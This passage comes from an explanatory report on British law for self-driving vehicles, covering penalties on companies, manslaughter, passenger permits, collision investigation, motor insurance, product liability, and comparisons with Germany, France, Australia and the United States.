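Cruise's penalties were tiny beside the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on the company. A business of that size could treat such fines as a running cost, and critics could fairly doubt that British fines will deter companies any better. That depends on the maximum penalty, which ministers have not set. Section 36 requires them to set it by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

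In its call for evidence, the UK government offered three models for the maximum penalty. It could be a share of turnover, like the 10% in the Gas Act 1986, or a fixed sum, with suggested bands from under £10 million to over £25 million. It could also follow data protection law, which sets the limit at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table applies these models to two invented companies: a British start-up with a turnover of £20 million, and a multinational group with a turnover of £100 billion, of which £50 million comes from Britain.

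| Possible maximum | Start-up | Multinational group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of British turnover | £2 million | £5 million |
| 10% of worldwide turnover | £2 million | £10 billion |
| Fixed sum of £25 million | £25 million | £25 million |
| £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million | £4 billion |

A fixed sum could ruin the start-up while hardly affecting the group. A penalty based on British turnover would affect the group even less, because robotaxi companies can run for years with little income in a new market. The data protection model avoids both weaknesses if ministers count the turnover of parent companies, as section 36 allows. Otherwise, a group could put its British robotaxis in a subsidiary that earns almost nothing. The start-up would still face a large maximum penalty, but the regulator could impose less.

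A high maximum penalty will deter few companies if the regulator rarely imposes anything close to it. Losing its permits almost certainly hurt Cruise more than the fines did. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, although it cited cost and competition rather than the collision. British ministers will have the same power to stop a fleet, and a company with investors will probably fear suspension more than a financial penalty.

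### Manslaughter and health and safety law

Companies can already commit crimes through the way they manage dangerous activities, whether or not their vehicles are authorised. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care. Its conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected, and senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach.

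Suppose directors learn that their software often fails to detect pedestrians in heavy rain, and they launch it in Manchester anyway. If the fault then killed somebody, a jury could convict the company. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety law, and may consider whether attitudes within the company encouraged the breach, so evidence like the NTSB's on Uber's safety culture would be relevant. The case would be much harder to prove if dozens of teams had each made small errors that no director knew about, or if nobody could explain why the software behaved as it did.

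Courts can impose an unlimited fine for corporate manslaughter. The sentencing guideline range in England and Wales is £3 million to £20 million for a company with turnover above £50 million, though judges can go higher for a very large company. If ministers choose a maximum regulatory penalty based on worldwide turnover, a company could pay more for a traffic infraction than for corporate manslaughter, although the manslaughter conviction would still do more damage to its reputation. Individual managers cannot be guilty of corporate manslaughter, but prosecutors in England and Wales can charge them with gross negligence manslaughter.

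The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to protect its workers and the public from risks arising from its work, as far as is reasonably practicable. A company can be convicted for exposing people to a risk even if nobody was hurt. Once the prosecution proves the risk, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Directors can go to prison for up to two years if the offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect.

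This law could already apply to a company that gives safety drivers exhausting solo shifts and never checks whether they are watching the road. But enforcement is weak, because the Health and Safety Executive normally leaves collisions on public roads to the police, who are used to investigating drivers. A company whose policies made a collision likely may therefore escape attention if there is a distracted safety driver to charge.

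Under the 2024 Act, a company that has paid a penalty for a fatal infraction can still be charged with manslaughter. The rule against punishing a company twice over the same safety information doesn't prevent this. Neither the penalty nor the charge depends on who holds the compulsory insurance, and insurers' claims against companies are separate.

### Passenger permits

The automated passenger services permit is the only part of the new scheme for companies that is already in operation. The Secretary of State grants permits in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments grant them in their own nations. For services in buses and similar vehicles, the Secretary of State grants permits throughout Great Britain. Each permit must specify the area, vehicles and period it covers, and any conditions.

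For a bus-like service, the local consent must come from the body that controls bus franchises. In London, Transport for London is both that body and the taxi licensing authority. The six-week rule applies when an authority does not respond or refuses without giving written reasons. Ministers must also consult traffic authorities and emergency services that the permit would substantially affect. Every permit holder must publish reports on how it keeps passengers safe and meets the needs of older and disabled passengers.

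Ministers can currently vary, suspend or withdraw a permit but cannot fine its holder. When the UK government asked about maximum fines for permit holders, it suggested bands from under £20,000 to over £1 million, far below those for authorised self-driving entities. Lower limits make sense for a late report on wheelchair access, but they would be inadequate for dangerous driving in a driverless pilot that started before the rest of the scheme, when the permit would be the regulator's main means of controlling the company.

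By autumn there was no sign of a permit in use. The government had aimed for driverless pilots in spring 2026, but on 1 November EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) still described Uber and Wayve's London rides as carrying licensed drivers. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that Transport for London had caused the delay by refusing to produce guidelines. Kersley spoke to people inside the transport body and the companies and found a more complicated story of internal disputes, the limits of the technology and a political struggle at City Hall.

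The missing guidelines may discourage a company from applying, because it cannot tell what would lead to a refusal. They cannot fully explain the delay, however, since an authority that says nothing for six weeks is legally taken to have consented.

The London Assembly's transport committee published its report on self-driving passenger vehicles on 12 October, according to the Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026). The committee objected that Transport for London, which licenses ordinary taxis and minicabs, has only one chance to influence a robotaxi service. EconoTimes reported that the committee wants the government to let Transport for London issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full regulations arrive in 2027. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also seeking more powers.

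There is a strong case for letting Transport for London withdraw its consent. Problems such as blocked bus lanes may appear only after it has consented and a fleet has grown, and its staff would probably notice them before the Department for Transport did. Letting it limit fleet sizes is more debatable. It runs the buses and the Underground, which compete with robotaxis for passengers, so companies might suspect it of protecting its own revenue. Ministers would still control authorisation, so neither change would let Transport for London decide whether a car drives safely enough.

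### Who investigates a collision

After a serious collision involving an authorised vehicle, three bodies could investigate. The police will look for crimes, the in-use regulator will decide whether to act against a company, and the inspectors will look for causes. TRL's *Post-Incident Investigation Framework* also assigns these three jobs to separate bodies.

The regulator will learn about collisions and infractions from several sources. A user-in-charge must report a collision to the police where existing law requires it, and licensed operators will be expected to notify the regulator. Ministers can also require reports from police forces and highway authorities. Manufacturers will report safety-related events under the new UN regulation. Companies may have more trouble reporting infractions, since a car that fails to detect a sign will not detect that it has disobeyed the sign. The government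 also counts minor breaches as infractions, such as stopping on a pedestrian crossing or carrying a child under 14 without a seat belt.

Inspectors can investigate collisions and near misses, whether or not the authorised vehicle was at fault. They can order people to hand over evidence or leave it untouched, and can search premises with a warrant, or without one in an emergency. Obstructing them carries up to two years in prison, but nobody will have to follow their recommendations.

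The UK government plans a "firewall" to stop the regulator from obtaining the inspectors' evidence. Inspectors could still use what the police or the regulator had already collected. Because of the firewall, two teams may have to collect the same logs and interview the same people.

A claimant or prosecutor may still want to use the inspectors' work in court. Ministers have yet to decide whether courts may admit it, and the rules for Britain's existing investigators differ. Courts cannot normally use a marine accident report to decide who was to blame, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 2014 that a family could rely on an air accident report in a negligence claim over the crash of a vintage biplane. A ban would help witnesses speak openly, but an injured cyclist might then have to pay experts to repeat the state's investigation. Ministers could keep witness interviews out of court while letting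 courts use the technical findings.

### What the car must record

Investigators will depend on the car's data because its occupants may have been asleep in the back or watching a film, or the car may have been empty. The call for evidence describes two kinds of record under the UN's guidelines for self-driving vehicles. A simple log would record when the system switched on or off, when a person touched the controls, when an emergency manoeuvre began and ended, and when the car detected a collision. After a serious event, the car would also have to save its sensor data, its movements, and the braking and steering that the software requested.

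A conventional event data recorder stores only basic facts, such as speed, braking and whether an airbag opened, so it could show that a car braked late. The additional data might show whether the software did not detect a pedestrian or detected them but did not brake, as happened with Uber's software in Tempe. That would determine whether the company needed to improve its sensors or its braking rules.

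The UN guidelines set no minimum period for keeping the data. The Law Commissions recommended 39 months, which covers the three years that people usually have to claim for an injury, plus three months to respond. The government is considering that period, but it is too short for some victims. In England and Wales, a child has until the age of 21 to claim, so somebody hurt at the age of five could sue 16 years later. There is also no time limit for prosecuting serious crimes such as manslaughter. The basic log is text and costs little to store, so ministers could require companies to keep it much longer after any collision that injured somebody.

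### How the inspectors compare with the NTSB

| | British inspectors | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Civil servants whom the Transport Secretary appoints | Independent agency whose five board members the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Road vehicles covered | Authorised self-driving vehicles | Any, in crashes it selects with the state concerned |
| Role of the companies | May comment on a draft report, if regulations allow | Can join an investigation as parties |
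| Conclusions | Causes, with no opinion on blame | Probable cause and contributing factors |
| Use of reports in court | Regulations will decide | Barred from civil claims for damages |
| Recommendations | Not binding | Not binding |

The inspectors will have less formal independence than the NTSB, which matters because a report on a fatal crash might have to criticise the department that authorised the car. Like Britain's air, marine and rail investigators, they will work inside the Department for Transport, but the government says they will act independently. The Act leaves the publication of reports to regulations, so ministers could strengthen that promise by requiring every report to be published promptly.

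The NTSB involves companies in its investigations, which gives it quick access to engineers who understand the technology but risks letting the companies influence the inquiry. It can exclude a company that breaks its rules, as it did with Tesla in April 2018, after Tesla released information about Walter Huang's crash during the investigation. British inspectors will be able to appoint outside experts if ministers make the necessary regulations, but it may be hard to find experts who do not work for the industry.

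The widest gap in the inspectors' powers concerns prototypes. The NTSB could investigate the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe, although no authority had certified the car as capable of driving itself. The British inspectors can investigate only incidents involving vehicles that are or have been authorised, so even with every part of the Act in force, they could not investigate if one of London's supervised robotaxis killed a pedestrian. The police would investigate, starting with the licensed driver.

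## Compensation for people who are hurt

Motor insurance normally pays for an injured pedestrian's carers and lost wages, which convictions and inspectors' reports do not cover. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 extends this insurance to collisions in which nobody was driving. The insurer pays the injured person first and argues later about who should bear the cost. For now the rule covers only vehicles on the government's self-driving list, which was still empty in June 2026.

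### What the injured person has to prove

After an ordinary collision, the injured person must prove that a driver was negligent. Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, they must instead prove that a listed, insured vehicle caused the accident while driving itself, and that they suffered injury or loss as a result. They do not have to prove that the software was faulty or that anybody was careless. A vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it.

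The insurer is liable even if the self-driving vehicle only partly caused the accident. If a self-driving car and a speeding van collide and injure a cyclist, the cyclist can claim the whole amount from the car's insurer, which can then claim against the van driver.

The Act does not define "caused", which could matter when the software drove well. Suppose a man runs out from behind a bus and the car brakes at once but still hits him. If a human driver had done the same, he would have no claim because the driver was not negligent. Against the insurer of a self-driving car, he could argue that the car was one cause of the accident and that he should recover at least part of his losses. A court might instead find that he caused it alone. The Law Commissions left such questions to the courts. Mondaq's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report* records their view that the 2018 Act was "good enough for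 now", and that most respondents agreed.

The rule also protects the person in the driving seat. Compulsory motor insurance does not cover drivers for injuries they cause to themselves, but a user-in-charge who is reading when the vehicle, driving itself, hits a bridge can claim like anybody else. Relatives of somebody who dies can also claim. The insurer does not have to pay under this rule for the car itself, goods it was carrying for payment, or property in the insured person's care. Its liability for damage to other people's property is capped at £1.2 million per accident, but there is no limit for death or injury.

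One policy will have to cover both human and automated driving. Just Auto reported that, before the rule took effect, the Association of British Insurers argued that a separate product liability policy for automated journeys would be too complicated and might leave victims without enough cover. With a single policy, an injured pedestrian can claim against the same insurer whether the software or a human was in control, but must prove negligence if it was the human. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* explains that the registered keeper will have to insure a car with a user-in-charge. For driverless vehicles, responsibility for insurance will depend on who owns the vehicle and on the operator's licence.

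An uninsured self-driving car is a harder case. If the car belongs to a public body exempt from compulsory insurance, such as a police force, that body pays. Otherwise the victim would normally turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry-funded body that pays when an uninsured driver is liable, but if software was driving, there may be no liable driver. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission treated uninsured vehicles as a separate problem in their 2022 report.

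### When the insurer pays less, or nothing

If the injured person was partly to blame, the insurer pays less, under the same rules that apply to any injury claim. A court decides what reduction is fair by comparing how far each side's conduct caused the harm and how blameworthy it was. Software cannot be blameworthy, so the 2018 Act requires the court to treat the vehicle's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The Act does not set out how to assess that behaviour, but a judge will probably ask how blameworthy a person would have been for driving the same way.

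English courts have held that they cannot reduce damages by 100% for contributory negligence, because a person who is entirely to blame has no claim to reduce. This may explain why the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was "wholly due" to their negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. This rule could apply to a driver who switches the system on despite a warning that snow is blocking the cameras. If the software should also have refused to start, the accident was not wholly due to the driver's negligence, and the driver would receive reduced damages. A passenger or pedestrian hurt in the same crash would still receive full compensation.

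The only exclusion that insurers may write into their policies for these accidents concerns software. They can refuse to pay an insured person who made alterations that the policy prohibits, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, if the alteration or missing update directly caused the accident. Someone covered by another person's policy loses cover because of an alteration only if they knew that the policy prohibited it. That protection does not extend to missing updates, so a husband who borrows his wife's car could lose his claim if he ought to have known that it needed a safety-critical update.

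The insurer must still pay anyone harmed who is not insured under the policy. It can then recover the money from the person who altered the software or ignored the update, as far as the policy allows.

These limits on exclusions could become expensive for insurers if hackers interfered with many cars at once, because they apparently could not exclude the resulting injuries. In *ABI's Bose on motor insurance reset as autonomous cars arrive*, Bose, who directs general insurance at the Association of British Insurers, describes cyber-attacks and systemic failures as new risks for motor insurers.

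### A £1 million claim

Suppose the full scheme is in force, and an authorised car hits a woman who steps into the road while looking at her phone. The car detected her but braked late. A court values her claim at £1 million, including lifetime care, and finds her 25% responsible, so the insurer pays her £750,000.

Section 5 then puts anybody else who is liable to her "under the same liability" to the insurer. If the authorised self-driving entity made the car and a defect in it caused the injury, the company would have owed her £750,000, since the 25% reduction applies to that claim too, so it owes the insurer the same amount. The insurer has two years to sue, starting when a judgment, arbitration award or binding agreement fixes what the insurer owes her.

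To recover this money from the company, the insurer has to prove a defect or negligence, as the pedestrian would have had to do without the 2018 Act. The company answers to the regulator as the authorised self-driving entity, but that role alone does not make it liable to the insurer, and the 2024 Act does not turn a traffic infraction into a right to damages.

| What happens next | Pedestrian receives | Insurer bears | Company bears | Car's owner bears |
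|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer proves a defect | £750,000 | Nothing | £750,000 | Nothing |
| The insurer cannot prove a defect or negligence | £750,000 | £750,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| The insurer settles early for £600,000, and a court later finds the company liable for £750,000 | £750,000 | Nothing | £750,000 | Nothing |
| The owner ignored a safety-critical update and can repay only £50,000 | £750,000 | £700,000 | Nothing | £50,000 |

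The figures exclude interest and legal costs. In the third row, the insurer recovers £150,000 more than it paid and must pay the pedestrian the difference, so it cannot profit from a low settlement. The Act also prevents the company from paying twice. If the pedestrian had already received £200,000 from the company, the insurer could recover no more than £550,000 from it.

Most claims are much smaller than this one. An insurer that has paid £4,000 for a sprained wrist will not spend £50,000 on software experts to get it back. Unless insurers and manufacturers agree a cheap way of sharing such costs, motor insurers will bear them and pass them on in premiums. Careful owners would then be paying for manufacturers' mistakes. Manufacturers would still feel some pressure, because insurers set premiums by model and a car that is expensive to insure is harder to sell.

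### What the 2024 Act will change

The 2018 Act still had its original wording in July 2026. When section 45 of the 2024 Act takes effect, it will remove the separate list and apply the insurance rule to authorised vehicles.

The meaning of "driving itself" will also change. At present it depends on whether the car needed monitoring, so an insurer could argue that a badly flawed system had always needed it. Under the new wording, a car is driving itself whenever it is travelling with an authorised feature engaged, however badly it drives. This should also help the victim when the person in the driving seat (the user-in-charge) ignores a transition demand. That person may have lost immunity from prosecution, but if the feature was still engaged, the insurer must pay without proof of fault.

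Another amendment makes the insurer's liability depend on whether an insured person was using the vehicle, rather than on whether the vehicle was insured. A thief is unlikely to count as an insured person, so someone injured by a stolen car that was driving itself may have to seek compensation elsewhere. Within two years of the first authorisation, ministers must report to Parliament on how the insurance rules are working.

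### Vehicles on trial

Anyone injured by one of London's supervised robotaxis will have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The car's insurer pays if the safety driver was negligent, which will be easy to prove if the driver was looking at a phone. Safety drivers cannot excuse themselves by saying that supervising software is unfamiliar work, since English courts hold even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

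The claim is much harder to win if the safety driver was paying attention. People supervising a car can fail to brake for an obstacle they are looking at. If a court decided that a competent driver might have done the same, the safety driver would not have been negligent. The pedestrian would then have to sue the companies over their software or their management of the trial, the kind of expensive dispute that the 2018 Act was designed to spare victims. The companies might settle, as Uber did with Herzberg's family, but they would not have to.

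As a result, a pedestrian hit by a prototype can have a weaker claim than one hit by a car that has passed the self-driving test. Listing prototypes under the 2018 Act would not solve this, because a car that needs monitoring does not count as driving itself. However, ministers could apparently list driverless pilot vehicles under that Act before the full scheme starts. They could also make a passenger permit conditional on the company's promise to compensate anyone its vehicle injures, without proof of fault. This promise would work for supervised services too, and a company confident in its vehicles would expect it to cost very little.

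### What counts as a defect

The insurer's main route to the manufacturer is the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Insurance Post's *Driverless car policies don't preclude product liability* notes that this law makes a producer strictly liable, so the insurer need not prove negligence. The insurer must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people in general are entitled to expect, given factors such as its marketing, its instructions and when the producer supplied it.

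The insurer does not have to find a faulty line of code to prove that the software was defective. In a 2008 case about a bicycle whose handlebar had snapped, the Court of Appeal accepted that a claimant can prove a defect without showing how it arose. Self-driving software may not contain a faulty line, because the company trains it on recorded driving instead of writing a rule for every situation.

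It is less clear how safe people are entitled to expect such software to be, and two English cases support different answers. In 2001 the High Court found that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective, although nobody could then have identified the infected bags. In 2018 the same court rejected claims over a type of artificial hip, after comparing its failure rate with those of other designs.

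An insurer would prefer the approach in the blood case and argue that people are entitled to expect a car not to hit somebody crossing a well-lit street, however well it usually drives. The manufacturer would prefer the approach in the hip case and produce figures showing that its fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers do. The hip case seems closer in one respect, because every car runs the same software, whereas an infected bag of blood differed from the others. But the fleet's low injury rate does not help a pedestrian who was hit because the car made a mistake that almost any sober driver would have avoided.

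A court could ask whether a careful and competent driver would have prevented the collision, since Parliament made that the minimum standard for authorisation. This test would be easy to explain to the parties, and it would stop a manufacturer from using good average performance to excuse an elementary mistake. It would also be stricter than the regulator's test, which requires an acceptable level of safety overall.

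Other limits of the 1987 Act will leave insurers with costs they cannot recover under it. If a self-driving lorry crashes into a shop, the lorry's insurer must pay for the damage, but the Act covers only damage to private property. Claims against a producer also end ten years after it supplied the product, and many cars stay on the road for longer. In both cases the insurer would have to prove negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has drafted a statement on when English common law makes somebody liable for losses caused by AI. The statement explains existing law and does not propose reforms, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

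### Unknown risks and later updates

A producer has a defence if, when it supplied the product, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for producers of such products to discover the defect. In 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought this "state-of-the-art defence" could be particularly important for self-driving vehicles.

The defence is narrow. It failed in the blood case because the risk of infection was known, even though no test could detect infection in a particular bag. Developers have known for years that software can misidentify a pedestrian, so a manufacturer could hardly rely on the defence by arguing that it had not foreseen one particular combination of darkness, clothing and bicycle. The defence might succeed if the software failed in a way that nobody in the industry had imagined.

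Software updates complicate the timing, as Freshfields also points out. Suppose a company sells a car in 2028, engineers discover a new kind of failure in 2029, and the car injures somebody that way in 2030. Under the 1987 Act, the test is what was discoverable in 2028, even though the company had a year to correct the software. The insurer would do better to sue for negligence, because a company that knows of a danger and doesn't correct it is probably careless.

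If a software update introduces the fault, the manufacturer can argue that the car was not defective when it was sold. The insurer would then have to treat the update as a separate product, but Pinsent Masons describes the 1987 Act as applying to physical products, and it is doubtful whether a download is one. A claim over software already installed in a new car is easier, because the insurer can argue that the car as a whole was defective.

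### The product liability review

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission's *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals, which are open for consultation from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

| Problem for a motor insurer | Present law | Provisional proposal |
|---|---|---|
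| Downloaded software | Probably not a product | Software and AI systems count as products, however the producer supplies them |
| Meaning of "defect" | Expectations of safety, with little case law | A clearer and more structured framework |
| Evidence that is exceptionally hard to obtain | The claimant must still prove the defect | The court may presume a defect unless the producer disproves it, and a mechanism would share the risk |
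| State-of-the-art defence | Available | Keep it, updated for digital products |
| Ten-year limit | Runs from supply | Starts again after the producer substantially modifies the product |

The presumption would matter most. In the £1 million case, it could require the manufacturer, which has the training data and the engineers, to show that its software was sound. But the proposal covers only exceptional difficulties, and a manufacturer might argue that a large insurer with its own experts does not face them, even if an injured pedestrian would. Since the insurer's claim depends on what the manufacturer would have owed the pedestrian, the final wording needs to specify whose difficulties count.

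Restarting the ten-year limit will also lead to disputes over which updates are substantial. Retraining the whole driving system should qualify and a new voice for the satellite navigation should not, but many updates will fall between the two.

The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, about when the full self-driving scheme should start. The government would then have to accept the recommendations and pass legislation, so the first authorised cars will almost certainly go on sale under the unreformed 1987 Act.

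### What insurers want

Insurers broadly accept that they should pay first. Their main complaint is that nobody has promised them the data they need to work out whether to pay without proof of fault, and whom to pursue afterwards. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, told Insurance Times that the arrangement would not work as things stood, because the legislation allows insurers to have data but there is "no mandate for access".

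Insurers have proposed requirements for information and data, as well as for safe handovers and cyber resilience, in Thatcham Research and ABI's *Insurer Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2024). Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham, ABI report on landmark Automated Vehicles Bill* lists data access among the industry's four main demands, along with clear limits on what each vehicle can do and openness about which software is authorised. Clyde & Co urged the government in *Automated Vehicles on UK Roads* (2025) to use the insurers' work when it writes the authorisation rules.

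The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data needed to decide a claim. The government accepted this in principle, according to Hogan Lovells, but the 2024 Act only lets ministers impose the duty through authorisation requirements and operators' licences. Without the duty, insurers would have to rely on the terms of their policies, which bind the car's owner but not the manufacturer, who may hold the data.

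There is also disagreement about how much data insurers need. The car's simple log would usually be enough to decide the victim's claim, but the insurer may also need the sensor data to recover the money from the manufacturer. Manufacturers have some reason to resist giving commercially valuable data to a company that is preparing to sue them. Ministers could sensibly give insurers automatic access to the log after any injury and leave access to the sensor data to the courts, which can already order parties to disclose evidence.

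Mondaq notes that the Commissions' proposal to keep data for 39 months covers only collisions that the car detects, and may leave out those in which no airbag inflates. An airbag is much less likely to inflate when a car knocks over a cyclist than when it hits a wall, so a cyclist could be badly hurt and the insurer might have no record showing whether the software was driving.

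## How other countries divide the responsibility

Germany and France have laws for self-driving vehicles, and Australia is still writing one. The United States has no federal law on who is responsible, so responsibility there depends on general vehicle safety law and the state where the car is driving. The table compares the rules for a vehicle that is driving itself.

| | Who is the driver in law | Who faces penalties for the driving | Who pays the victim first | What the human must do |
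|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (enacted, mostly not in force) | Nobody, as far as the driving itself is concerned | The authorised self-driving entity, through a regulator | The vehicle's insurer, without proof of fault | Respond to a transition demand |
| Germany (in force) | Whoever switched the system on; nobody in a driverless vehicle | People who were careless; companies pay only administrative fines | The owner's insurer, without proof of fault | Stay ready to take over; for driverless vehicles, respond remotely to the vehicle's signals |
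| France (in force) | The person in the driving seat, without criminal responsibility for the system's driving | The manufacturer, if its negligence killed or injured somebody | The insurer of a vehicle involved, usually in full | Take over when asked; obey the police and give way to emergency vehicles |
| Australia (planned) | The company behind the system answers for it | That company | State and territory injury schemes | Stay ready to take over if the system needs it |
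| United States (varies by state) | In California, whoever sits in the driving seat or, if it is empty, whoever switched the system on | The company, through federal recalls and, in stricter states, permit sanctions | Usually the insurer of whoever was at fault | Watch the road during tests; no federal standard |

### Germany

Since 2017 the German Road Traffic Act has allowed cars to drive themselves while somebody sits ready to take over. Under section 1a, which the legal publisher Haufe reproduces, whoever switches on the system and uses it counts as the driver, even if they are not steering. The driver may look away but must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances make it necessary.

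In practice, a German driver who uses the system as intended may be about as safe from punishment as a British user-in-charge, because fines and convictions in Germany require fault. But the user-in-charge will have immunity, while the German driver will depend on a court agreeing that nothing was obviously wrong.

German civil law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The injured person seldom needs to rely on this, because the vehicle's owner is liable even if nobody was careless. The owner avoids liability only if an outside event that nobody could have prevented caused the accident. Compulsory insurance covers the owner's liability, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. German owners have been liable without fault since 1909, so Germany did not need a new rule like the one in Britain's 2018 Act. Unlike Britain, Germany limits the owner's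 liability for deaths and injuries in one accident, and it doubled that limit from €5 million to €10 million for cases in which an automated system was driving.

The car must also record when and where control passes between the person and the software, and the record must be kept for three years after an accident.

A second reform took effect on 28 July 2021 and removed the need for a driver in vehicles that run in approved areas. According to the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a person must still act as technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency. The supervisor approves or rejects a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it is stuck, and switches the system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, but does not have to watch the road constantly.

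In Germany, the owner of a self-driving vehicle has to maintain it, organise its supervision and insure the supervisor. These duties would be a heavy burden for a family, but the government's 2021 bill assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future. The owner will usually be a transport company, in much the same position as Britain's licensed operator. The bill estimated the cost to business at about €10.8 million a year.

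The supervisor is more exposed to liability. A 2026 briefing by the research service of the Bundestag describes the supervisor as a new liable party. German criminal law punishes only human beings, so a supervisor who approved a manoeuvre into the path of a cyclist could face prosecution for negligent killing, but the company whose software proposed it could not. Elish's warning about blaming the nearest human applies here, although the supervisor has no duty to catch mistakes that the vehicle doesn't report.

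In Germany, a company needs permission from the federal motor transport authority to test a prototype on public roads, whereas in Britain it usually needs none.

### France

France still treats the person in the driving seat as the driver but has removed most of their criminal responsibility. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Ordinance n° 2021-443* (2021) explains that parliament authorised the government in December 2019 to adapt the highway code to self-driving vehicles. The resulting ordinance of 14 April 2021 makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for deaths and injuries that occur while the system is driving within its conditions of use, if prosecutors prove the manufacturer was negligent.

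The Automobile Club Association's *La voiture autonome arrive dans le code de la route* called France the first European country with a complete set of rules for these vehicles. Under those rules, the driver becomes responsible again after taking over, or after failing to do so in the time allowed. The rules also cover driverless transport on fixed routes or in fixed zones, where staff can intervene remotely. The driverless transport rules were due to take effect by 1 September 2022, according to the Automobile Club Association's *Véhicules autonomes*.

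French compensation law is the most generous of the five. Under a 1985 statute, the insurer of a vehicle involved in an accident must fully compensate injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause, which courts rarely find. The woman in the British example, who received £750,000 of her £1 million claim, would probably receive all of it in France, whether a person or software was driving.

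### Australia

Australia's plan is the closest to Britain's. Existing Australian law applies only to human drivers (CarExpert, *Have your say on self driving vehicles on Australian roads*). A new Automated Vehicle Safety Law would make a corporation, called the automated driving system entity, responsible for the system's safety.

The Australian plan includes a general duty on that company to keep the system safe, as far as is reasonably practicable. The British Law Commissions considered such a duty and chose narrower offences instead. The duty would let an Australian regulator act against a badly managed company before one of its cars broke a traffic rule. But the duty is vague, and companies would learn what counts as reasonably practicable only as cases reached the courts.

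Australian ministers prefer to compensate victims by extending the existing state and territory injury insurance schemes. Only some of these pay without proof of fault, so a victim's right to compensation could depend on the state or territory where the crash happened.

Australia's transport ministers agreed in 2022 that the law on self-driving vehicles would be national, according to the National Transport Commission, which consulted on the whole framework in 2024. As of 2026 parliament had not enacted the law, and companies need separate permission for each trial, as the law firm Astris Law points out.

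### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can act afterwards if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The company must then recall the vehicles, which for a robotaxi fleet usually means updating the software. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated systems. It has proposed extending that order for three years, which Consumer Reports supports in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

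Waymo faced these powers twice in November 2026. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of its vehicles over their behaviour around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over places where people direct traffic by hand. The recalls came days after California barred Waymo's cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

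California regulates self-driving vehicles far more closely than the federal government does. Companies need separate state permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to offer the vehicles to the public. They must also show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages. The state can restrict or suspend a permit.

Until recently, California police had nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Since 1 July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 has allowed officers to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. Britain's traffic infraction would serve much the same purpose but could also carry a financial penalty.

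Arizona still relies mainly on companies' own statements. The governor's order of March 2018, most of which the state made law in 2021, lets a company run cars with nobody inside once it has declared in writing that they can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. No expert has to check whether the declaration is true. The company must also accept that it can be ticketed if a car breaks a traffic law.

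Other states are now writing rules for driverless lorries. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that the move from testing to deployment has met public wariness and lawsuits.

### Bills in Congress

No bill on self-driving vehicles had become US federal law by late November 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would set federal safety standards, override state laws on self-driving vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against the current draft, though she still expected the parties to reach an agreement.

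If the bill overrode state laws before the federal standards were ready, California would lose its power to check robotaxis before they carried passengers, and no federal agency would yet have taken over the job.

A separate bill on road funding, the BUILD America 250 Act, includes a federal framework for self-driving lorries and other commercial vehicles that cross state lines (Holland & Knight, 2026). It passed a House committee in May with support from both parties. Safety campaigners say it would speed up the use of untested vehicles, but Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee next year, has said he will not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce it.

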